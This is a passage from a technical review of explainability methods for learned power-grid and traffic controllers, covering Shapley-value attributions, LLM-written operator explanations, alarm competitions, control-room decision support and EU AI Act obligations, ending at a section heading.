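Engineers can leave a neural controller in charge, rather than replace it with a tree, and add a separate program that explains its decisions. The grid runs exactly as well as before because the explanation does not change any action, but the explanation may be wrong about the neural network. This matters especially after a failure, when a plausible but false explanation would mislead investigators. Butt and Schäfer (2024), in *Why Reinforcement Learning in Energy Systems Needs Explanations*, argue that learned voltage control needs explanations partly so that people can investigate the damage properly.

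### A controller with written explanations

*XRL-LLM* (Jadhav, Sevak and Bui, 2026) describes a system in which a PPO policy controls the voltage, a feature-attribution method called KernelSHAP scores the policy's inputs, and a large language model turns the highest scores into a short text for operators. The team posted the study as a preprint in March 2026 and has since published a peer-reviewed version in *Energies*, with the same headline results in its abstract.

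The grid is a standard test model of a local distribution network with 33 buses, the points where lines, customers and equipment connect. Power enters at one substation and flows outwards along branches. The voltage drops along the way, especially when demand is high. The policy has to keep the voltage at every bus between 95 and 105 percent of its nominal value.

The policy receives 37 inputs: the 33 voltages, the on-off states of two capacitor banks and the positions of two tap changers. A tap changer adjusts a transformer's voltage ratio in steps. At each decision the policy can switch one capacitor bank, move one tap changer by one step, or do nothing, which makes nine possible actions. The reward penalises deviations from nominal voltage, buses outside the limits and unnecessary switching. Training took 50,000 steps, or about five minutes.

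| Demand | Average reduction in violations | Buses outside limits, before → after control | Test episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 71.4% | 1.6 → 0.0 | 7 |
| Normal | 96.8% | 7.8 → 0.2 | 26 |
| Heavy | 92.7% | 15.4 → 1.0 | 8 |
| Critical | 86.1% | 22.6 → 3.2 | 9 |
| All | 90.5% | 10.7 → 0.9 | 50 |

The policy cut voltage violations by 90.5 percent on average and left none in 58 percent of episodes. The low figure for light demand is probably an artefact of the averaging. If two of the seven light-demand episodes began without violations and counted as zero reduction, and the policy removed every violation in the other five, the average would be 5/7, or 71.4 percent.

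### Dividing a decision among its inputs

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 as a fair way to divide a joint payoff among players. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives the example of a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law together and none can do so alone, so each has a Shapley value of one third.

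For a controller, the players are the input readings and the payoff is the policy's output for the chosen action. Let $v(S)$ be the output when only the readings in the set $S$ are available. With $n$ inputs in the full set $F$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracket is the amount that input $i$ adds to the output when the readings in $S$ are already available. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly those readings come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount an input adds when the readings arrive in random order.

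Suppose a policy has two inputs, load and voltage. Its output for switching on a capacitor bank is 0 with neither input, 0.2 with load alone, 0.4 with voltage alone and 1.0 with both. If load is added first, it contributes 0.2 and voltage contributes 0.8. If voltage is added first, it contributes 0.4 and load contributes 0.6. Averaged over the two orders, load contributes 0.4 and voltage contributes 0.6.

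These shares don't show how the inputs work together. The two readings add a total of only 0.6 on their own, and the other 0.4 appears only when both are available. A different policy, in which load always adds 0.4 and voltage always adds 0.6, would have the same shares but respond very differently if one sensor failed.

Shapley values are the only way of dividing a change in output among the inputs that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the whole change, two inputs that always add the same amount get equal shares, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. The fourth condition, linearity, is that the shares for a weighted sum of outputs are the same weighted sum of the shares for each output. Linearity helps an operator who wants to know why the policy chose one capacitor bank over another, because subtracting the shares for one bank's score from those for the other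 explains the difference between the scores. If the reading at bus 17 contributes 0.50 to the score for one bank and 0.45 to the score for the other, it contributes only 0.05 to the difference. Jadhav and colleagues' system explains only the chosen action, so its text could give bus 17 as the main reason even though that reading hardly affected the choice between the two banks.

### How KernelSHAP estimates the shares

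With 37 inputs there are $2^{37}$, or about 137 billion, sets of readings to test. KernelSHAP tests a small sample instead. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced the method, which approximates the policy's output by a simple sum,

$$g(z) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i z_i ,$$

where $z_i$ is 1 if reading $i$ is available and 0 if not. It finds the scores $\phi_i$ by linear regression, giving each set of $k$ readings the weight

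$$w(k) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{k}\,k\,(n-k)} .$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that a regression with these weights over all possible sets returns the exact Shapley values. In the two-input example, each single reading has a weight of 1/2. The sum must equal 0 with no readings and 1.0 with both, so the two scores must add up to 1. Of all such pairs, 0.4 and 0.6 have the smallest total squared error relative to the separate outputs of 0.2 and 0.4. Each score is 0.2 above the corresponding output.

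With 37 inputs, a set containing one input has a weight of 1/37, while a set containing 18 has a weight of about six trillionths. Very small and nearly complete sets therefore largely determine the scores. Jadhav and colleagues tested 80 sets per decision to estimate 37 scores, which leaves considerable room for sampling error. They call the result a complete decomposition with no unexplained residual because the scores add up to the change in output. But the regression forces this sum, so the total would be right even if the method credited the wrong inputs.

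KernelSHAP is popular because it needs only a policy's inputs and outputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists studies that have applied it or related methods to traffic lights and to emergency control of power systems.

### Voltages that cannot occur together

A neural network cannot run with a reading missing, so KernelSHAP fills each gap with values from other situations. Jadhav and colleagues recorded 50 states while a random policy controlled the grid, and condensed them into 15 typical ones. To test a set of readings, KernelSHAP keeps those readings, takes the rest from each typical state in turn, and averages the policy's outputs.

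KernelSHAP treats the inputs as independent, but grid measurements are not. Suppose a short line joins two neighbouring buses near the end of a branch, and both are at 0.93 of nominal voltage, compared with 0.98 in a typical state. KernelSHAP will test combinations in which one bus is at 0.93 and the other at 0.98. No realistic flow would cause such a drop across the line, so this state never appeared in training and the policy's output there may be arbitrary. That output still enters the regression and can affect the scores for the real decision.

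Microgrids provide an even clearer case. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Local Interpretability for Transparent Microgrid Resilience Energy Management*, by Nejati Amiri, Annaz and colleagues, explains a battery controller using LIME, a related method that changes the inputs slightly and fits a simple formula to the outputs. One input is net energy, which is renewable generation minus the sum of three loads. If generation is 100 kilowatts and the loads total 60, net energy is 40. When LIME lowers only generation, to 50, net energy stays at 40 although it should be −10. An engineer can learn little about how the controller uses generation and net energy in practice from its response to these contradictory inputs.

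Another option is to fill each gap only with values compatible with the remaining readings. This avoids impossible states, but it can give credit to inputs the policy doesn't use. Suppose sensors A and B always show the same value, high half the time and low otherwise, and the policy outputs 1 when A is high and 0 when it is low, without using B. When both are high, the output is 0.5 above average. Filling gaps independently gives A the whole 0.5 and B nothing, which correctly describes the policy. Filling them with compatible values gives each sensor 0.25, because B's reading determines A's. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* describes a variant called Causal SHAP that also accounts for dependencies between inputs. But when 33 voltages rise and fall together, any method that fully accounts for this will tend to spread the credit over many of them, and a list of the top three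 will be less informative.

### Whether the text matches the scores

An operator who relies on a written explanation assumes that the text matches the scores, that the scores match the policy, and that the policy's action is right. Any of these can be false while the others are true, so each needs its own test.

GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, writes the text. It receives all the voltages, the chosen action, the three inputs with the largest scores, and background information on the voltage limits, the devices and the network layout. It has to describe the situation, justify the action, predict its effect and name buses to watch. Jadhav and colleagues compared its texts in 30 scenarios with sentences from a fixed template and with the scores alone. GPT-4o-mini also did all the judging, with no human participants. It rated each version from 1 to 5 on four qualities without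 being told which method had produced it.

| Quality | Bare scores | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 2.82 | 3.32 | 4.12 |
| Actionability | 1.64 | 2.35 | 4.29 |
| Completeness | 2.24 | 2.83 | 4.17 |
| Conciseness | 3.15 | 3.86 | 3.96 |
| Average | 2.46 | 3.09 | 4.13 |

None of these ratings measures whether the text matches the scores. "Accuracy" covers the voltages, the action and the physics. Under the rules for "actionability", only texts that connect the problem to its solution and do more than restate the scores can rate highly, so the bare scores were almost certain to do badly. Jadhav and colleagues justify using a language model as judge by citing a correlation of 0.514 with human ratings, but that figure comes from summaries of ordinary text. *Evaluating the effectiveness of LLMs for explainable deep reinforcement learning* (Belouadah, Ruiz-Rodríguez and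 colleagues, 2025) uses a better design, which rates an explanation's soundness separately from its fidelity to the feature attributions and includes human experts.

Most of the high rating seems to come from the background information. In 15 scenarios with critical demand, texts averaged 4.23 with it and 2.80 without it, which is lower than the template's 3.09 in the main test. A language model given the voltages, the action and the devices could probably write a convincing justification without any scores. Jadhav and colleagues varied the number of scores from one to ten but did not test the model with no scores or with random ones, which would have shown how much the text depends on them.

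The background information can also introduce errors. In the study's example of a good explanation, heavy demand on a downstream branch causes low voltage at bus 17, and the capacitor bank at bus 24 would help. In the standard 33-bus model, buses 17 and 24 are on separate branches, whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1, so a capacitor bank at bus 24 would do little for bus 17. The explanation is fluent and specific, and an operator who did not check the map might well act on it.

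### Whether the scores match the policy

To test the scores, Jadhav and colleagues changed the load at the bus with the highest score so that its voltage moved towards the nominal value. They then recalculated the power flow for the whole network and checked whether the policy chose a different action. They note that overwriting one voltage without this recalculation would produce a physically impossible state. This is a good reason to recalculate, but KernelSHAP had produced the scores by mixing voltages without doing so.

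The controller's action changed in 52 percent of cases under light demand and 81 percent under critical demand, averaged over the three highest-scoring inputs. For the highest-scoring input alone, it changed in 86 percent of cases under critical demand. Jadhav and colleagues conclude that the scores identify real causes and are most reliable when the grid is under the most stress.

But the test needs a comparison with randomly chosen buses. Changing the load at one bus changes the voltages along the whole branch, so the action might have changed almost as often for a neighbouring bus with a low score. Under critical demand, raising a very low voltage to normal also requires a large change in load, which makes a different action more likely whatever the bus's score. If random buses changed the action in 75 percent of cases, a result of 81 percent would be weak evidence for KernelSHAP.

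A comparison of three attribution methods provides some of the missing evidence. The action changed in 65 percent of cases with KernelSHAP's scores, 53 percent with LIME's and 46 percent with scores based on the network's gradients, so KernelSHAP was the best at identifying influential inputs. The average text ratings were much closer together, at 4.08, 3.96 and 3.72 respectively. A reader would therefore be unlikely to notice from the text alone that the underlying scores were poor.

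### Whether the policy is right

A faithful explanation of a bad decision is useful because it exposes the fault. If a policy switches off a capacitor bank because it has learned to overreact to one voltage, a faithful explanation would attribute the action to that voltage. But the language model in this system has to justify whatever action it receives, so it may make a bad action sound reasonable. Researchers could test this by giving it deliberately harmful actions and counting how often it warns the operator.

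The 90.5 percent reduction compares the grid before and after control, so it does not show that the policy's decisions are good. The study does not include a conventional voltage controller. It attributes the remaining violations under critical demand to the distance between some buses and the nearest device, which is easy to check. Even if each tap changer had 33 positions, the two tap changers and two capacitor banks would have only $33^2 \times 2^2 = 4{,}356$ combinations. A program could calculate the power flow for each combination and find the best one. It could also control this small network by moving towards that combination, a rule that anyone can state.

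The preprint also contains inconsistencies that make the policy hard to assess. All three terms of the reward are penalties, so the total should never exceed zero, but the average reward per episode reportedly rose to +17.3. The list of actions places the tap changers at buses 6 and 28, while a test case description puts one at bus 0. A wrong location in the language model's background information would lead to wrong advice, even if the scores were perfect.

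*An End-to-End Explainable AI Framework with Automated LLM-Based Natural Language Explanation Generation* (Nanduri, Hussain and Bui, 2026) uses language models to explain predictions about energy systems. A later measurement can show whether a prediction was right. A controller's decision is harder to check, because a later measurement cannot show what would have happened if the controller had taken another action.

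### Decisions with delayed effects

KernelSHAP explains one decision at a time. *xSRL*, a paper by Shefin, Rahman and colleagues from the 2025 AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, objects that this leaves out what is distinctive about reinforcement learning, where an action changes later states and its benefits or harms may come much later. Suppose a policy raises a tap at four in the afternoon, when every voltage is within limits, because demand usually rises at five and the policy can change only one device at a time. The scores would attribute the decision to the four o'clock readings without showing the later violation that the policy was avoiding.

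The voltage study hardly tests this problem. It draws one level of demand per episode and apparently holds it constant, so the policy has no evening peak to prepare for and only has to choose a good order for a few switches.

Beechey and colleagues adapt Shapley values to reinforcement learning by separating three things to explain: behaviour (the choice of action), outcomes (the rewards that follow), and predictions (estimates of those rewards). They show that earlier work with Shapley values did not explain outcomes. Suppose the reading at bus 17 raises the probability of switching on one capacitor bank from 0.5 to 0.9, but the policy's other option would have kept the voltage just as stable. The reading then has a large effect on behaviour and almost none on the outcome. The same reading might also make the critic, the network that estimates future reward, lower its estimate, which would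 give the reading a large Shapley value for the prediction. An engineer who mistook that value for the one for the outcome might pay for a backup sensor that would not improve control.

Explaining outcomes takes a lot of computation, because the program has to estimate how well the policy would do over time with each set of readings missing. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents ways to reduce this computation. The explanation is still a list of inputs with a number for each, so it does not describe the sequence of events that leads to the reward.

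Shefin and colleagues' method describes sequences more directly. It trains two critics for a finished policy without changing it. One estimates future reward, and the other estimates future harm:

$$Q_{\text{risk}}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma_{\text{risk}}^{\,k}\, c_{t+k} \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Bigr].$$

Here $c_{t+k}$ is the penalty for breaking a safety rule $k$ steps later, and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ determines how much weight later penalties get. For the tap change at four o'clock, the risk might be 0.02 if the policy acts and 0.30 if it waits. An operator could see from this that acting now prevents a later problem, but could not tell which problem.

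The method also groups similar states and draws a graph of how the policy's actions lead from one group to another. In a simulated navigation task, the graph correctly predicted the agent's action in 63.4 percent of steps, but only 32 to 34 percent for agents with added safety training. The risk estimates had normalised errors of 33 to 63 percent. In a study with 270 students and online participants, people who saw both the graph and the estimates answered questions about the agent at least as well on average as those who saw only one, but none of these tests involved a control room.

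The critics estimate what will happen after an action, but they don't show why the policy chose it. A PPO policy picks actions from its own probabilities and doesn't use a risk critic that engineers trained later. If the risk of waiting is high, the policy may have raised the tap for that reason, or it may have learned to raise it every afternoon. The estimates would still help an operator decide whether to accept the action. Shefin and colleagues also use the risk critic to block dangerous actions and substitute safer ones. This makes the critic part of the controller, so its errors can affect performance.

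### A battery controller explained without Shapley values

*Explainable Data-driven Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for Optimal Energy Management in Buildings* rejects SHAP methods for reinforcement learning. It argues that scores that add up input by input will be unstable because a policy depends on whole sequences of states and actions, but it does not test this on its own controllers. It distills decision trees and also measures how profit changes when a new controller is trained without one of the inputs, repeating this for each input in turn.

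The data come from an office building in Karlsruhe with solar panels and a battery. The table shows the profit in euros for two reinforcement-learning methods, compared with the building's existing controller. A2C is a simpler method related to PPO, and both train an actor and a critic.

| Inputs | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| All | 568 | 223 |
| Without battery charge level | −294 | −368 |
| Without current demand | 591 | 436 |
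| Without price | 31 | 310 |
| Without humidity | 33 | 342 |
| Without demand forecast | 430 | −9,237 |

Both methods clearly need the battery's charge level. The other results are harder to believe. Removing humidity increased PPO's profit by half but cost A2C nearly all of its profit, about as much as removing the price of electricity did. The study gives only one total for each case, without the variation between repeated training runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance in training.

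Removing an input before training shows how well a new controller can do without it, while KernelSHAP is used to examine how the installed controller uses it, which is what the operator wants to know. The installed controller might rely heavily on current demand even though a retrained one can do just as well with the forecast.

The trees describe the trained controller only roughly. The A2C controller earned €568 over the test period, while the tree distilled from it would have earned €29, or 5 percent as much, if it had controlled the battery itself. The engineers lose no profit by using the tree only as an explanation, but the tree's low earnings show that it leaves out most of what makes the controller good. According to the study, this includes charging the battery ahead of expected demand.

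Another tree in the study shows how such an approximation can mislead. The team fitted it to records of the building's existing controller. The tree has leaves for charging and discharging but none for idling, and the team concludes that the existing controller never idled during this period. Yet they describe the same controller as idle at night when they compare its actions with A2C's.

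## What control-room operators need from an explanation

Feature attributions and distilled trees describe how a controller turns its inputs into an action. When a line is overloaded or soon will be, and a program recommends a switching action, a control-room operator has a few minutes to accept it or find something better. Knowing what the action will do to the grid and how long the decision can wait may help the operator more than knowing which readings influenced the neural network.

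### An assistant that recommends

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* (2020), Marot, Rozier and colleagues at RTE propose an assistant that recommends actions and leaves the decisions to people. They argue that someone has to coordinate with other operators and answer for the result, and that only people can reasonably do this today.

Operators currently watch dozens of screens, rely mostly on experience to think of possible actions, and test them by hand in a simulator. A proposed assistant would replace the screens with a single list of tasks, an arrangement called hypervision. Each entry would show the problem, its priority, the time left to solve it, recent related events, and the available actions with their expected effects.

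The team illustrates the operator's problem with a shift that starts at seven in the morning. The forecast shows that an incident in area 1 could overload lines at about nine, and three corrective actions would be available. Another incident could hit area 2 at about half past eight. Only one preventive action would help there, and the operator has a couple of minutes to start it. She can wait for the eight o'clock simulation before acting in area 1, since it may show that the problem has disappeared. But she has to decide about area 2 on an uncertain forecast, and she needs to know whether the action would make area 1 less secure. She could not settle any of these questions from a list of the neural network's most influential inputs.

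Marot and colleagues warn that persuasive recommendations could lead operators to rely on the assistant and gradually lose their knowledge of the grid, which they would need most when the assistant failed. They therefore want operators to keep solving problems by hand. They also want the assistant to report how the grid developed after each action, because operators currently get little such feedback. They prioritize interpretability over post-hoc explanation because they think an assistant whose behaviour operators can explore does not have to provide an explanation every time. They have not tested this design proposal on operators. They suggest that future tests measure how well people do the task, what they learn from it and how usable they find the assistant.

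### An alarm before the failure

An operator can also benefit from a controller that gives no reasons, provided it warns her in time that it is about to fail. RTE and its partners made such warnings a task in the 2021 L2RPN competition, which *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes. Agents ran the 36-substation grid for 24 separate weeks, again with an opponent that disconnected lines. They could raise an alarm at any step, but when they did, they had to name one of three areas of the grid.

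The organisers modelled the operator's attention as a budget. Each alarm cost one point, the budget grew back by 1.5 points a day, and it could never exceed three. An agent could therefore raise at most three alarms in a row. An alarm counted if it came between 10 and 60 minutes before the blackout. Later than that, an operator would have no time to study the problem, and earlier alarms were too vague to be useful. The ideal was 35 minutes. With a lead time of $\ell$ minutes, a valid alarm scored

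$$S = 100\left(1 - \left(\frac{|35-\ell|}{25}\right)^2\right)F,$$

where $F$ is 1 if the agent named the right area and about two thirds if it did not. (The paper prints the formula without the square, but only the squared version reproduces its published scores.) An alarm 45 minutes ahead that named the wrong area scored 56. A week without a blackout scored 100, and a blackout without a valid alarm scored −200. The average over all weeks made up 30 percent of the final score, and the cost of operating the grid determined the rest.

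| | Winner | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Weeks completed | 16 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| Blackouts with a valid alarm | 5 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Alarms per day | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Alarm score | 51.94 | 31.17 |
| Operating score | 59.80 | 54.69 |
| Final score | 57.45 | 47.63 |

An agent that completed 16 weeks without raising a valid alarm would have had an alarm score of zero, so both agents' warnings had some value. In the three blackouts that the winner missed, its best alarm came ten minutes beforehand, which was too late. Most late alarms followed an attack on a high-voltage line that brought the grid down almost immediately.

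The alarms predicted the timing of trouble much better than its location. The published scores imply that only one of the nine valid alarms identified the right area, although guessing among three areas should have got about three right. An operator who trusted the other eight would have started looking in the wrong part of the grid. The winner also raised 0.63 alarms a day, or roughly 80 over the whole test, in which it had eight blackouts.

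The winning agent used a neural network to predict how actions would change the spare capacity of the lines. It searched for sequences of up to four actions and simulated the ones the network ranked highest. If a line was overloaded and no sequence relieved it, the agent raised the alarm. An operator can understand that the agent has found no solution without knowing how the network ranked the sequences. With half an hour left, she can run her own simulations and look for actions outside the agent's list. Because of the alarm, she also doesn't have to check every action the agent takes, which people cannot do attentively for a whole shift.

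This works only if the alarm system can tell which problems the agent will fail to solve. Marot and colleagues tested a rule that raised an alarm whenever one line was out of service and another was overloaded. The rule gave a valid warning in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios when paired with an agent that never acted, and in 10 when paired with an expert agent that simulated its actions. A second rule, which also simulated the loss of each line that the opponent might attack, raised these totals to 21 and 13. The passive agent was easier to predict because it never resolved an overload. The expert agent often did, so the rules used the alarm budget on problems that it later solved.

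The competition represented the operator only as a number in its scoring formula, and no person acted in that role. The results show that agents can produce timely alarms about half the time, but not how a person would respond to 80 alarms and eight blackouts.

### Explanations for learning, transparency for deciding

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025, *iScience*) gives the most detailed account of what operators need. A group of 32 researchers and practitioners developed its three scenarios with the grid operators RTE and TenneT, the German and Swiss railways, and the Portuguese air traffic authority.

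In the grid scenario, an assistant recommends ways to relieve congestion in real time and learns from the operator's responses. In the railway scenario, trains run late or a track closes, and staff have to change speeds, routes or platforms within minutes. The railways are considering two systems, one that reschedules trains by itself under supervision and one in which people and the program suggest and check solutions together. In the air traffic scenario, a supervisor decides when to split the airspace into more sectors or merge them. The program predicts when a change will be needed and either recommends it or carries it out.

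In the grid scenario, every decision has a deadline called the Last Time To Decide, which is the time of the incident minus the time the action needs to take effect. If the incident in area 2 would happen at 8:30 and starting a generator takes 85 minutes, the operator has to decide by 7:05. If a substation switch takes effect in five minutes, she can wait until 8:25 and use a better forecast. When an assistant displays this time for each action, the operator can see which decisions she can safely postpone.

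Mussi and colleagues derive several requirements from the scenarios. The assistant should reduce the number of screens and the amount of information an operator has to process. It should tell her clearly when it is uncertain, and she must be able to return to manual control. She should also have an active role, such as setting goals for several agents, because people who only supervise soon lose concentration and eventually their skills. Her trust should match what the assistant can do. The team considers simple explanations insufficient for this because the operator has to take them on faith. They prefer assistants that let her try alternatives and see the results.

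The team distinguishes explanation, which gives the reasons for something the assistant did, from transparency, which shows what it is doing now. In training or in a review after the shift, explanations can help operators build a mental model of what the assistant can do, where it fails and how it will probably behave. During an incident, operators need current information about the grid and the assistant's plan.

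Mussi and colleagues list goals, trade-offs and constraints as the parts of a plan that may need explaining. Suppose the plan is to split a substation at five o'clock. The screen already shows this action, so repeating it explains nothing. The operator may want to know the goal, such as keeping a line within its limit if a neighbouring line fails. She may also want to know the trade-off, such as a higher load elsewhere, and any practical constraint, such as a switch that a technician has to operate on site. If she can adjust the plan, this information has to stay visible while she does so.

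They also suggest that operators may not need to understand the algorithm, provided its actions are safe. Railway rescheduling comes closest to this. The signalling system works independently of the rescheduling program and keeps trains apart whatever the program proposes, so a bad proposal causes delays but no collision. A grid control room could get closer to this by using separate software to check every switching action against the N-1 rule. Operators would then have less need to understand the algorithm to prevent a blackout, though they would still want to know whether a safe action was a good one.

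### What a tool in use shows its operators

The Dutch grid operator TenneT uses an assistant of this general kind, called GridOptions. *Power Grid Topology Control* (2026), a survey, describes it as the first decision-support tool for switching actions in real control rooms. Operators use it in the evening, when they check the next day's forecasts for grid overloads. They can therefore wait about an hour for its results, far longer than during an incident.

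The first version of the tool covers nine substations in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have changed the power flows. According to Viebahn and colleagues, it calculates the flows for all relevant layouts, discards the unsuitable ones, and uses a shortest-path algorithm to find good sequences of layouts for the day. It then selects 20 to 30 strategies that differ in their strengths and in the substations they use. The tool has no trained policy to explain, although its designers describe it as AI.

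The dashboard shows a table for each strategy with four values per time step: the highest line loading with all equipment in service, the highest loading after the loss of any one element, the number of substations to switch, and the number of substation splits in force. Yellow and red mark values above the warning thresholds. The operator can open detailed flow results from the simulator that TenneT uses in its daily work, and can view each substation in the graphical style of the existing control system. The dashboard also marks equipment that nobody can switch remotely.

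An operator can use this table to reject the strategy with the lowest loading because it needs six switches, and choose one that needs two and stays within the limits. She can also consider information the program lacks, such as the presence of a technician working at one of the substations. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, argue that operators are less likely to trust a program too much or too little when they see evidence for and against several options than when they can only accept or reject a single recommendation.

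Viebahn and colleagues report that the tool's strategies were a significant improvement on both doing nothing and strategies that operators already knew. This comparison evaluates only the strategies. To learn whether the dashboard improves decisions, TenneT would have to compare what operators choose with and without it, including on days when the forecast is wrong.

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis based partly on observation in TenneT's control room, describes, among other problems, forecasts that differ from real conditions. When the forecast is wrong, operators have to search through many separate systems for a remedy. Koster also points out that GridOptions gives operators recommendations but does not work through a problem with them.

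Developers can also ask operators for explanations. In *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, researchers showed operators possible layouts and asked, "would you switch this topology, and if not why?" They turned the answers into constraints for the optimiser. If an operator rejects every layout that splits a certain substation during maintenance, the program can stop proposing such layouts, and nobody has to explain them again. Similarly, the objectives in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning* (Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) include not only line loading but also switching actions, the number of splits and the time spent away from the standard layout, because grid operators use these criteria themselves.

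Showing consequences works equally well for a neural controller. *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022) describes a demonstration in which a learned agent suggests several switching actions and the screen shows the likely result of each. The operator chooses one, and the program calculates the new state of the grid. She can compare the predicted results without knowing why the agent suggested those actions, although she can't tell whether a better one was left out.

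### Whether explanations improve decisions

There is little direct evidence that any of these displays helps operators decide. Mussi and colleagues say there is limited evidence on how transparency affects response time, workload and situational awareness. They mention exploratory studies that support showing a short explanation first and the details only if the operator wants them. Shefin and colleagues tested how well people understood a simulated agent, but not how well they made decisions with its help.

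Most experiments on explanations come from other fields, such as predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) reviewed 32 studies that measured how well people understand a model when given explanations. They describe results in this area as mixed and sometimes negative, and argue that the studies measure up to three different things. On a grid, these would be whether operators know the right action, can predict what the controller will do, and can tell when it is wrong.

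An explanation derived from a model can directly improve only a person's ability to predict the model's output. Chen and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about what people already know about the task, such explanations cannot help them find the right answer or detect the model's errors. In the voltage study, for example, only an operator who already knew that buses 17 and 24 are on separate branches would notice the error in the language model's advice.

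The team also ran experiments with people, and produced the supposed machine output themselves to control what participants knew. Participants agreed with the machine more often when the researchers prevented them from using their own knowledge, and also when the explanation matched their intuitions. Chen and colleagues note that these experiments support their theory but don't directly test its theorems. The second result suggests that a control-room operator may accept a bad action if the explanation matches her own reasoning.

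Higher agreement between operators and a program can make decisions worse even when accuracy rises. Suppose the program makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are good. Without explanations, operators accept 64 of the good ones and 8 of the bad ones, so they judge 64 + 12 = 76 correctly. With persuasive explanations, they accept 76 good ones and 18 bad ones, so they judge 76 + 2 = 78 correctly. Agreement rises from 72 to 94 percent and accuracy rises by two points, but operators carry out more than twice as many bad actions. On a grid, these explanations would have done harm, because accepting a bad switching action may start a cascade, while rejecting a good one may require some redispatch.

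A useful test with operators would therefore include some recommendations that the researchers know to be wrong, and report separately how often operators accept the right and wrong ones. It would also need a group that sees only the simulated consequences, so that the researchers could tell whether an explanation of the controller adds anything to a forecast of what the grid will do.

### Operators, engineers and investigators

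People other than operators also need to understand a controller, and they have more time to do so. In the slides *Explainability, interpretability, & safety in ML for electric power systems*, MIT researcher Donti lists three questions that people ask about a model on the grid: whether they can deploy it with confidence, what it prioritises or misses, and how to find out what went wrong.

An operator with only minutes to act mainly needs an answer to the second question for the present case. The most useful display shows her the simulated result of each option, including what would happen if any one element were lost, and the option's Last Time To Decide. It also warns her if the controller has found no solution. A short statement of the controller's goal can help her notice that it is solving a different problem from hers. Attribution scores are less suitable because she would need time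 to check them, and they don't predict the effect of the action.

An engineer who approves a controller has weeks or months and has to consider situations that have not happened yet. Explanations of single decisions cover too few of them. A small interpretable policy is valuable at this stage because the engineer can look for faults in the rule itself, such as a traffic-signal score that falls when another car arrives. For a neural policy, Donti proposes formal verification. The engineer specifies a set of inputs $\mathcal{X}$ and a set of acceptable outputs $\mathcal{Y}$, and software calculates the set $\mathcal{R}$ of all outputs that the policy can produce from those inputs. The policy passes if

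$$\mathcal{R}(\mathcal{X}, \pi) \subseteq \mathcal{Y}.$$

For example, $\mathcal{X}$ could contain every state in which one of two parallel lines has a loading above 0.9, and $\mathcal{Y}$ every action except disconnecting the other line. A successful proof covers all these states, including those no simulation has reached, but it does not cover rules the engineer forgot to specify.

Engineers can also build a rule into the controller. In one of Donti's examples, a final layer replaces any action that would break a constraint with the nearest permitted one, and the network trains with this layer in place. In a simulated building, such a heating controller used 24 percent less energy than the existing controller and kept about the same level of comfort. In another example, the final layer guarantees stability even if the network's weights are random, as long as the grid stays within the assumed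 range of uncertainty. The engineer then has to understand the constraint and its assumptions but not the network. Donti says the drawback is computing time.

To reconstruct particular decisions after a blackout, an investigator needs a record of the exact inputs, the version of the policy, any random choices, the options it simulated, the alarms, and what the operator saw and did. The investigator can then rerun the same policy and change one thing at a time. If correcting one faulty measurement makes the policy choose a safe action, that is strong evidence that the measurement contributed to the failure. Feature attributions can help the investigator choose which measurements to test first, and there is time to recalculate the power flow for each test. An explanation that a language model wrote during the event is evidence of what the operator read, but it does not establish why the policy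 acted as it did.

### Control that acts in seconds

Some control actions, such as emergency load shedding, must happen within seconds, too soon for an operator to review anything first. At four words a second, a person could read 20 words in five seconds, with no time left to decide. Speed is one reason to use learned controllers in such emergencies, and waiting for approval would remove that advantage.

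Traffic signal controllers pose a similar problem because they make so many decisions. A controller that reconsiders its choice every five seconds makes 17,280 decisions a day at one junction, so staff in a traffic control centre can review only a small sample. Mussi and colleagues note that rules such as the EU's AI Act increasingly require human oversight, but that how far people can exercise it is still an open question.

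For control this fast, people have to decide in advance. Engineers can decide which actions the controller may take, verify its behaviour within those limits, and install independent protection that works even if the controller fails. Operators can decide when to switch the controller on or off, for instance by disabling automatic load shedding in an area where a hospital is running on a single supply line.

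## What EU law requires of AI in road traffic and electricity supply

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will make some of these advance preparations compulsory. It regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, and most of its duties concern "high-risk" systems. Providers, the companies that develop and sell a system, must meet technical requirements. Deployers, such as the city or grid operator that uses it, must supervise it and follow the provider's instructions.

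Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses. Point 2 covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management of critical digital infrastructure and road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. The provider's duties for a learned controller therefore depend largely on whether the controller counts as a "safety component".

### When a controller is a safety component

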